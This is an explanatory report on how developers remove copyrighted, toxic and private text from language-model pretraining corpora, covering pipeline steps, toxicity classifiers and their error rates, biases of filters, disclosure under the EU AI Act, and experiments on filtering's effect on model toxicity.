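# Removing copyrighted, toxic and private content from pretraining corpora: the main methods and their trade-offs

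## What is a pretraining corpus, and what do developers try to take out of it?

A pretraining corpus is the text a language model first learns from. For the largest models, it contains more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from public websites. Text copied from the web at this scale includes copyrighted novels and news stories, abuse, phone numbers and home addresses, and pages whose owners have since refused to let AI companies use them. Developers try to remove some of this before training starts, using a pipeline, a chain of programs that read billions of documents and delete, edit or leave unchanged each one.

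### From text to model

In pretraining, the model repeatedly takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the corpus. This sum treats each token in a threat the same as each token in a recipe, because it has no term for whether a passage is true, legal or kind.

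Predicting how a text continues can involve other tasks, such as translation. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an English sentence followed by the words "translated to French is". A model that predicts the continuation well has translated the sentence.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given an abusive forum thread, it will tend to produce more abuse. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Corpus filters act only on pretraining, so their effects are clearest in base models, and post-training may mask them in a finished assistant.

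### Common Crawl and the corpora made from it

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, started in 2007. By February 2024 it held over 250 billion pages in 97 snapshots, each a separate crawl of the web, according to *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but many developers start from Common Crawl because crawling the web takes resources and expertise.

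C4, an early corpus from Google researchers, comes from a single web snapshot from 2019. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad words", which left about 172 billion tokens. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines 25 snapshots from 2020 to 2023 with code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia. It has three trillion tokens, about four-fifths of them from the web. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, contains 15 trillion tokens of English from 96 snapshots.

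### The pipeline, step by step

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a sequence of processing steps that Penedo and colleagues reused for the first stages of FineWeb. The first step checks only each page's web address, not its text, and drops the page if the address matches a blocklist made up mainly of adult sites. RefinedWeb's developers also blocked Wikipedia and other well-curated sites because they expected users to add clean copies separately.

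Developers next use a tool to try to extract the article from each web page's HTML, which also contains menus and adverts. Common Crawl offers plain text, but Penedo and colleagues found too many menus left in it, and their small models scored better when trained on text they had extracted themselves. A language classifier then scores each document. The FineWeb team kept documents with an English score of at least 0.65, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of documents meet this threshold.

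Quality filters mostly check a document's form. For example, the FineWeb team dropped a document if no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation, or if two-thirds of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. To choose such rules, the team applied each of 16 candidates separately and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of the filtered text. They adopted the three rules that raised benchmark scores most.

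Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-duplicates need a method such as MinHash. FineWeb's version lists every run of five words in a document (its 5-grams) and computes 112 short fingerprints from them. Any one fingerprint matches between two documents with probability s, the share of their combined 5-grams that occur in both. The fingerprints form 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and over 99.9% for s = 0.9. The program keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

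Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In the 2013 snapshot that they examined, the remaining tenth was full of adverts and keyword lists, and it made a worse training set than the removed text. They settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately.

Toxicity filters examine a page's text. Soldaini and colleagues trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for "not safe for work" material, and removed only the sentences that scored above a threshold. C4's word list is blunter because a single listed word removes the whole page. FineWeb uses no toxicity classifier and relies on the address blocklist.

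Masking replaces personal information with a marker and keeps the rest of the document. Dolma's developers masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They removed any document that contained more than five of these.

| Step | Effect on a document | Published share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Drops it | – |
| Text extraction | Edits it | – |
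| Language identification | Drops it | Dolma: 62% of bytes |
| Quality filter | Drops it; some rules cut single lines or paragraphs | FineWeb: 22% of tokens for its three own rules |
| Deduplication | Drops it; Dolma's makers also cut repeated paragraphs | FineWeb: from 36 to 20 trillion tokens |
| Toxicity filter | Dolma: cuts sentences; C4: drops the page | Dolma: 5.5–7.3% of content |
| Masking | Edits it; drops it if dense with personal items | Dolma: 0.02% of documents edited, 0.001% dropped |

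The steps meant to reduce harm thus remove far less text than those meant to make the corpus more useful. Soldaini and colleagues also found that their quality, content and duplicate filters overlapped very little in the text they removed, so one kind of filter cannot replace another.

The order of these steps varies, partly to save computation. Dolma's developers removed duplicate pages first so that the quality and toxicity filters had fewer pages to score. They removed repeated paragraphs last, because the gaps this left in a page could disrupt the analysis of its content.

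### Four targets that differ in kind

This pipeline has no step for detecting copyrighted text because, according to Soldaini and colleagues, current tools can't do so reliably in a corpus of this size. Instead, they chose their sources carefully and left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of several lawsuits.

Copyrighted text is difficult to identify because its status depends mostly on facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, when it appeared and what the owner has since permitted. A classifier may be unable to tell a Victorian sonnet from a skilful imitation written last year, though only the imitation is protected. Toxicity, by contrast, can be judged from the text itself, although readers disagree about where it begins and Soldaini and colleagues concede that it has no single definition.

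Even a licence notice on a web page doesn't reliably show that the text is openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes "license laundering", in which someone reposts a protected work under a licence they had no right to grant. It also points out that the open licences on Dolma and FineWeb cover the collections and leave the copyright in each document with its author. Only a small fraction of the web carries an open licence, so a perfect copyright detector set to remove everything protected would delete most of a web corpus. In practice, developers who act on copyright therefore go after narrower targets, such as pirate sites.

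Personal information falls between the two. An email address has a recognisable format, but whether a first name, an employer and a town together identify someone depends on what other data exist.

An opt-out is a rights holder's statement that their content must not be used for AI training, and it can change after the text is collected. Site owners usually opt out in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may fetch or use. Many began to block AI crawlers only in mid-2023, when Common Crawl had already been archiving the web for about sixteen years. A developer can follow the version of the file in force at the time of the crawl, or apply the current version to old snapshots, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did for their Swiss open models in *Apertus*.

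### Memorisation and extraction

Two of the harms depend on memorisation, a model's capacity to output passages of its training text word for word or nearly so. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage by prompting it, for example with the passage's opening words. Successful extraction proves memorisation, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, since another prompt might have worked.

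When a model leaks personal details or reproduces protected books verbatim, it is repeating text from its corpus. It can produce toxic output without repeating its corpus, because it can compose an insult that appears nowhere in it. An opt-out concerns the use of text for training, so a developer can breach it even if the model never repeats a line.

Repetition in the corpus makes memorisation more likely, and Penedo and colleagues cite earlier work that links deduplication to less memorisation. But they deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online unchanged for ten years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times.

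### How to measure a filter's errors

A classifier scores each text, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. Soldaini and colleagues removed 5.5–7.3% of the content when they set the threshold for their toxicity classifiers at 0.4, and 29.1–34.9% when they set it at 0.0004. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally scored better on benchmarks, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left their corpus, Dolma, short of its target size.

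A filter's recall is the share of its target content that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged content that is actually target content. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 documents are toxic. A filter with 90% recall removes 9,000 of the 10,000 toxic documents. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 990,000 harmless documents (its false-positive rate), it removes 19,800 of those. Although this rate is low, only 9,000 of the 28,800 removed documents are toxic, which is a precision of 31%.

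A toxicity filter can have low precision on a pretraining corpus because toxic text is rare. With a toxic share π, recall r and false-positive rate f, precision equals rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). The same filter would have 98% precision on a test set in which half the documents were toxic, and 4% on a corpus in which one in a thousand was. Interpreting a precision figure therefore requires knowing the share of toxic text in the sample used to measure it.

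Whether 31% is acceptable depends on how much text the developer can spare. The filter in the example cuts the toxic share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also removes 2% of the harmless documents.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can test such numbers on Dolma, FineWeb and Apertus, whose makers published their data or the code to rebuild it. The leading commercial developers publish almost nothing comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the subject, which states that the company used diverse datasets and a processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists deduplication and classification among the company's cleaning methods.

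The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl but not which snapshots. OpenAI writes that it applies robots.txt signals, uses a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude, and runs "advanced data filtering processes" against personal information. It gives no thresholds, error rates or amounts removed. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is vaguer. In the section for large public datasets, Google lists sectors such as education and law, and it writes that its process "may" involve filtering pornographic or violent content.

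This use of "may" is common. In August a research group in Dublin complained, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), that such wording leaves readers unsure whether a company applied a given filter. The group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that lack one. The group grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C. Apertus gets an A and an A+, so the form does not prevent a good answer. The law has still had some effect. No major provider had published a summary when Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) described the grading method early in the year.

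Developers were disclosing less before the law took hold. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers filter harmful text. The developers of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such filter, and recent reports tend to give generic descriptions. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a marked fall from the year before (Stanford University, 2025).

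OpenAI has made one of its filtering tools available for inspection. In April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and redacts personal details such as names and bank account numbers, including in training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI does not mention the tool in its training summary for GPT-6 Astra.

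## How is toxic text detected, and how often are the filters wrong?

Developers look for toxic text with tools ranging from lists of banned words to large language models that process whole pages. Tools that are more expensive to run tend to make fewer mistakes, but all of them make many. In a test by Microsoft researchers on web pages labelled by experts, OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to identify toxic pages, missed about a fifth of them. Perspective API, for years the standard tool, missed about half.

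### Word lists and address lists

C4's makers used a blocklist called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". A program checks whether each page contains any word on the list. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't account for what a word means in its sentence. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that the many uses of "bitch" in a collection of historical newspapers all referred to female dogs or other animals. A word list also flags pages that quote a slur to discuss it, and it misses threats in polite language.

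The choice of word list determines which kind of harm a developer removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched web pages from August 2024 for terms on two lists. The most frequent matches for the C4 list were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The most frequent matches for a list based on HateBase, a collection of hate speech terms, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", which can easily match innocent text.

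*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) indirectly measures the effect of the C4 list. The Microsoft team used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. It rated 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages and 2.1% of the C4 pages as toxic. Nearly all of the difference was sexual content, which fell from 2.2% to 0.5%. Hate and violence was 0.2% in Common Crawl and 0.3% in C4. The list therefore seems to remove pornography and little else, although C4's other filters also changed the mix of pages.

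Blocklists of web addresses, such as the one used for RefinedWeb, take even less computation because they ignore the text. They work against sites devoted to pornography, but they can't catch an abusive comment thread on an ordinary news site. FineWeb relies on such a list, and 3.9% of it is toxic according to Mendu and colleagues' labels, almost as high a share as in unfiltered Common Crawl.

### Small classifiers and Perspective API

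Dolma's makers used fastText, a method for training very small classifiers. A fastText classifier averages learned numerical values for the words and short phrases in a sentence and turns the average into a score. It runs quickly on ordinary processors but takes little account of word order. Dolma's classifiers were trained on online comments with human toxicity labels, published by Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

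Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, a free online service launched in 2017. A developer sends it a short text and receives scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers that used the service to filter training data.

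Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, a far higher share than on the web, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such texts are toxic. Developers therefore have to choose a threshold by trial, and small changes greatly affect how much text they remove. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that filtering C4 with Perspective API kept 85% of documents when everything that scored above 0.2 was removed, 57% at a threshold of 0.1 and 22% at 0.05. If Mendu and colleagues' figure of 2.1% for C4 is about right, at most one in seven of the documents removed at a threshold of 0.2 was toxic in their sense.

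The service also has practical limits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, which Jigsaw's published documentation doesn't mention. Developers can split a page into pieces to get all of it scored, but this multiplies the number of requests. Each request takes about a tenth of a second, so a billion in sequence would take more than three years. Developers can send many at once, but only within a quota that Jigsaw sets.

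Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer who filtered a corpus twice with the same threshold could have removed different documents each time.

Perspective API will run only until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February and won't directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues don't think any existing classifier is an adequate successor. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's comment data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI can change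 the model behind its free moderation service at any time, a weakness Perspective API shares.

Some developers had already built their own copies of Perspective API. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier designed to reproduce the API's judgements. Its scores had a 0.8 correlation with the original's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. A copy can run without a quota and doesn't change without notice, but a high correlation doesn't show whether the original was right.

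Classifiers also disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same web sentences. Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences. Profanity-check, a small open tool, flagged 2,155, and Dolma's fastText classifier flagged 2,649. The fastText classifier flagged 77% of the sentences that Perspective API did, but these made up only about 13% of its own total. Profanity-check flagged 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier did. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which classifier was right, but it shows that a developer who switches tools will remove largely different text.

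### Toxic pages and pages about harm

Many false alarms come from pages that discuss something harmful without promoting it. Mendu and colleagues call such pages "topical" and reserve "toxic" for pages that promote harm. For example, a guide to vomiting in secret is toxic, while clinical advice on eating disorders is topical. They apply the distinction to hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

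Topical pages make up 10.6% of FineWeb, compared with 3.9% for toxic pages. A filter that relied only on subject matter and removed both groups would have a precision of about 27%. It would remove news reports, health advice and legal information along with the abuse.

To test whether a detector can tell the two apart, the team had GPT-4o search a million random Common Crawl pages for any link to the five kinds of harm. They chose 491 pages from the roughly 50,000 it found and some unrelated ones. Two experts labelled these independently, then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement score before the discussion was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

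The team's detector is a long prompt that gives GPT-4o the definitions and worked examples and tells it to reason step by step. They compared it with Perspective API, which they ran on 500-character pieces of each page, taking the highest score. They also used 1,680 sentences from a public OpenAI test set to test several detectors, including Llama Guard 3, Meta's open model for checking chatbot inputs and outputs.

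| Detector | Web pages: precision | Web pages: recall | Sentences: precision | Sentences: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 80% | 51% | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-4o prompt | 87% | 79% | 72% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3, with examples | – | – | 64% | 78% |
| HarmFormer | – | – | 64% | 84% |

The prompt did best on sexual content, with 89% precision and 87% recall. For hate and violence, precision fell to 73% and recall to 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. The results also depend heavily on which model is given the prompt. Recall on the web pages was 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 23% with the smaller Gemma 2. All of these models are old now, and a newer one might do better.

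The web page figures may overstate the prompt's accuracy, because the team repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on this set. Up to a third of the 491 pages were toxic and many others were topical, so the set is both richer in toxic text and harder than an ordinary crawl, and its precision figures can't be carried over to a whole corpus. The initial search may also have missed some harmful pages. It picked out about 5% of its random pages, whereas the final prompt later rated 7.5% of Common Crawl pages as toxic or topical. Any toxic pages the search missed are absent from the test set, so true recall could be lower.

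The other obstacle to using a large model on a whole corpus is computing time. On one high-end graphics processor, Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Celadon, a small classifier they trained on Llama's labels, took five minutes. At these rates, a billion texts would take about 34,000 processor-hours with Llama and 830 with Celadon.

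HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues' classifier, follows the same approach. It has 149 million parameters and was trained on about 250,000 pages labeled by the GPT-4o prompt. It reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and rates the text as safe, topical or toxic for each kind of harm. On new pages it reached 88% precision and 81% recall overall, but only 59% precision and 44% recall for hate and violence. These figures measure how often HarmFormer agrees with GPT-4o's labels, so a toxic page that it catches but GPT-4o missed counts as a mistake.

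### The Apertus filter

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also used labels from a large model to build the toxicity filter for Apertus. The filter covers English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, first converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small two-layer network, trained separately for each language, then turns the embedding into a toxicity score. The team removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

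Most of the training examples came from ToxicCommons, a dataset that Arnett and colleagues made from out-of-copyright books and newspapers. They had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias: racial, sexual, religious and against disabled people. They had refined the instructions for Llama using just 15 passages that people had labelled.

The Apertus team counted a passage as toxic if its ratings added up to more than zero. This is much stricter than Arnett and colleagues' rule, under which a passage with a total of 3 usually needs no treatment. The stricter threshold matters because Llama rated almost any description of violence above zero. In the sample that Arnett and colleagues used to train Celadon, roughly seven in ten of the passages with any rating above zero had a violence rating above zero. The Apertus networks may therefore have learned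 to recognise accounts of war and crime as much as abuse.

Old books and newspapers also differ from the web pages that the filter is used on. *Common Corpus* (2025) warns that Celadon wasn't designed for web text and may not work on it without adaptation. The warning doesn't mention the Apertus networks, but they were trained on the same dataset. When Arnett and colleagues did the reverse and ran a classifier for modern web text on old documents, it gave high scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless words such as "army". ToxicCommons lists no Chinese texts, so the training examples for the Chinese network seem to come only from a second dataset, of comments labelled for sexual toxicity.

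The Apertus team set aside a tenth of the labelled examples and kept the version of each network that was most accurate on them. Their description of the filter gives no error rate, but they released the networks so that others can test them. Celadon, the nearest comparison, rated 98.5% of passages correctly for bias against disabled people, but a program that always answered zero would do almost as well. After Arnett and colleagues adjusted for how rare the higher ratings are, Celadon's accuracy was 70–75% across the five categories, measured against Llama's ratings.

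A developer who removes a fixed 5% of documents in each language knows in advance how much text each will lose, and doesn't have to assume that a score of 0.9 means the same in Polish as in Dutch. But the share removed stays the same however much toxic text a language contains. Suppose 2% of documents in one language and 10% in another are toxic, and the networks score every toxic document higher than every harmless one. In the first language, the filter removes all the toxic documents, but three of every five documents it deletes are harmless. In the second, it deletes only toxic documents but leaves half of them in the corpus.

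If a share π of documents is toxic and a filter removes a share k, its precision can't exceed π/k and its recall can't exceed k/π. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of pages in FineWeb, an English corpus, are toxic. At that rate, a filter that removes 5% of pages would have a precision of at most 78%, even if it caught every toxic page.

Much of the corpus never went through this filter. The team exempted code, mathematics and two English web collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because developers had already selected those for educational value. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first five trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens, so none of that text was filtered for toxicity.

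Selecting for quality doesn't reliably remove toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two older quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a chosen reference collection. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. The one based on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore left text with a higher share of flagged sentences than before. A classifier for educational value may do better, as the Apertus team assumed in making its exemption.

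The Swiss developers have since released a successor, on 14 July 2026 according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). The details here apply to the first version.

### Whose text the filters remove

Filtering errors matter more if they fall mainly on certain groups. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, a 2021 study of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that filtering was associated with a loss of terms for groups that face discrimination. Arnett and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

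Stranisci and Hardmeier then compared seven filters. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl and used software to find people's names. They matched the names to Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, to identify each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people, and 79% of these mentions were of men. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

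| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
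| Quality filter (Reddit links) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, and the fastText classifier removed them at three times the rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that toxicity filters systematically make women less visible in training data. But the effect on the whole sample is small. The C4 list reduced women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. For Perspective API, the gap between Western women and Western men was four or five mentions per sample.

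The quality filters have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The one based on Reddit links removed a third of the mentions of women and over 40% of the mentions of men, which raised women's share to 24.7%. A developer worried about representation therefore has more reason to check the quality filter than the toxicity filter.

Part of the gender gap also arises because toxicity filters are meant to remove sexual content. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that such removals aren't necessarily bad, but they didn't measure how many of the flagged sentences were harmful. They also removed only individual sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted every page that contained a listed word and so must have lost more mentions. Their method identifies only people with a Wikidata entry,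 so the results don't cover text about anyone else.

### Dialects and other languages

Counting names shows who a text mentions but not who wrote it. The best-documented errors affecting writers are those of Perspective API, partly because Jigsaw published some of its own tests. In an early test, the service scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues review later studies in which it flagged African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often. It also tended to miss hate that relies on background knowledge instead of abusive words. A filter with both faults can delete a group's own writing while keeping hostile text about that group.

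Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the model relies on surface features such as dialect markers and identity terms. They can't confirm this, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training comments. Either the labellers' backgrounds or their instructions could have produced the same pattern.

Errors also differ between languages. Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In one test it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a threshold between those values would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one. Ranking documents within each language, as the Apertus team did, avoids this problem. But it requires a classifier for every language, and the team trained nine classifiers for a corpus with 1,811 languages. Perspective API covers 18 languages and Detoxify seven, and Mendu and colleagues tested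 their detectors only on English.

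## Does removing toxic text make a model less toxic?

Removing toxic text from the pretraining data makes a base model write less of it, but the filters developers normally use have only a small effect. Strict filters reduce toxic output much more, but they also make the model worse at recognising abuse and answering questions. It is uncertain how much filtering benefits a finished assistant, because post-training suppresses toxic output anyway. In some small experiments, post-training worked better on models trained on more abusive text.

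### Filtering and base models

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest published set of experiments. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, a corpus from 22 sources that include books, code and research papers. To study toxicity, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, trying five thresholds in all. They used a copy of C4 that hadn't been filtered with C4's word list, and tested that list separately.

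They then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. The last two columns compare each model with the one trained on unfiltered C4, after fine-tuning for each task. Recognition is an average over four tests of spotting hateful or offensive text, and question answering covers about 30 datasets, mostly on subjects unrelated to toxicity.

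| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 42% | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 42% | 84% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | 40% | 81% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | 35% | 71% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | 30% | 65% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | 20% | 55% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
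| C4 word list | 79% | 32% | 75% | −1.8% | – |
| Least toxic 8% removed | 92% | 50% | 88% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Removing the 5% of C4 that scored highest for toxicity reduced the share of harmless prompts that drew a toxic continuation only from 42% to 40%. The Apertus and Dolma filters removed similar shares of text, so they may not have achieved much more, though they used other classifiers and were applied to other corpora. To halve the rate on harmless prompts, Longpre and colleagues had to remove 39% of C4. On the Pile, a filter that removed about as much reduced the rate only from 44% to 31%.

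Perspective API both chose the text to remove and scored the output, which could exaggerate the benefit. A model may learn to avoid what the tool flags and still produce abuse that it misses. But the word list, which doesn't depend on Perspective API, reduced toxic output almost as much as a Perspective filter that removed a similar amount of text, so using the same tool twice doesn't explain the whole effect.

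Quality filters had the opposite effect. When the team removed the text least like Wikipedia and books, the models' overall toxicity score rose by 7–11%. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters tend to keep sentences that toxicity filters flag. That finding can't fully explain the increase, though, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxicity, by about 10%.

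### Why question answering suffers

Several results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that question-answering scores did not fall simply because the filtered corpora were smaller, though the researchers concede that size may be the reason. A quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the scores by 1.2%, and one that kept 46% raised them by 0.7%. Removing the least toxic 8% also raised them. The researchers also trained every model for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so when a corpus was smaller, pages were repeated and the model did not train on less text.

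A more likely cause is that a strict toxicity filter removes a good deal of useful prose along with the abuse. The documents in C4 that Perspective API scored as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average, and a quality classifier rated them above the low-scoring ones. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile, with the most profanity and sexual content, but they were also among the best written. Leaving them out lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%.

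The team didn't delete a random quarter of C4 for comparison, so they can't fully separate the two causes. They also had no budget for repeat runs, so a change of less than one per cent may be chance, though chance probably doesn't explain the steady decline across five thresholds.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Besides limiting a model's use in content moderation, a weaker ability to recognize toxicity may make the model harder to detoxify. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with a clear internal concept of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. If so, a developer who plans to detoxify a model after pretraining might do better to leave toxic text in the corpus, or even to add some.

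A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a property such as toxicity tends to correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. There are more properties than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing the model along one also shifts it along others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of property i as its largest overlap with any other property, max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, where each v is a property's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With N properties in M dimensions, the largest overlap between any two properties is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

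They first trained a toy model to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions, where this minimum is 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the rest. As the team added examples of the rare patterns, their entanglement fell towards the average. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text would mix up its representation of toxicity with unrelated ideas.

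The team then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. They kept the amount of ordinary text from C4 the same in every version and trained each version twice.

To look for the concept of toxicity inside the models, the researchers fitted a probe to each attention head, a component that combines information from earlier tokens. A probe is a simple classifier, which here used the head's internal numbers to predict whether a text was toxic. They used 8,960 labelled statements about minority groups from the ToxiGen dataset. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. However, the 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes,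 and steering uses these heads.

Activation steering shifts the output of the 30 best attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The team compared it with a prompt that asks for respectful output and with two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. In the table, toxicity is a Perspective API score from 0 to 100. Loss is the average −log p per token of ordinary web text, so higher is worse.

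| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
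| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the C4-only model given the same treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below that of the C4-only model. With DPO, 10% and 15% worked about equally well.

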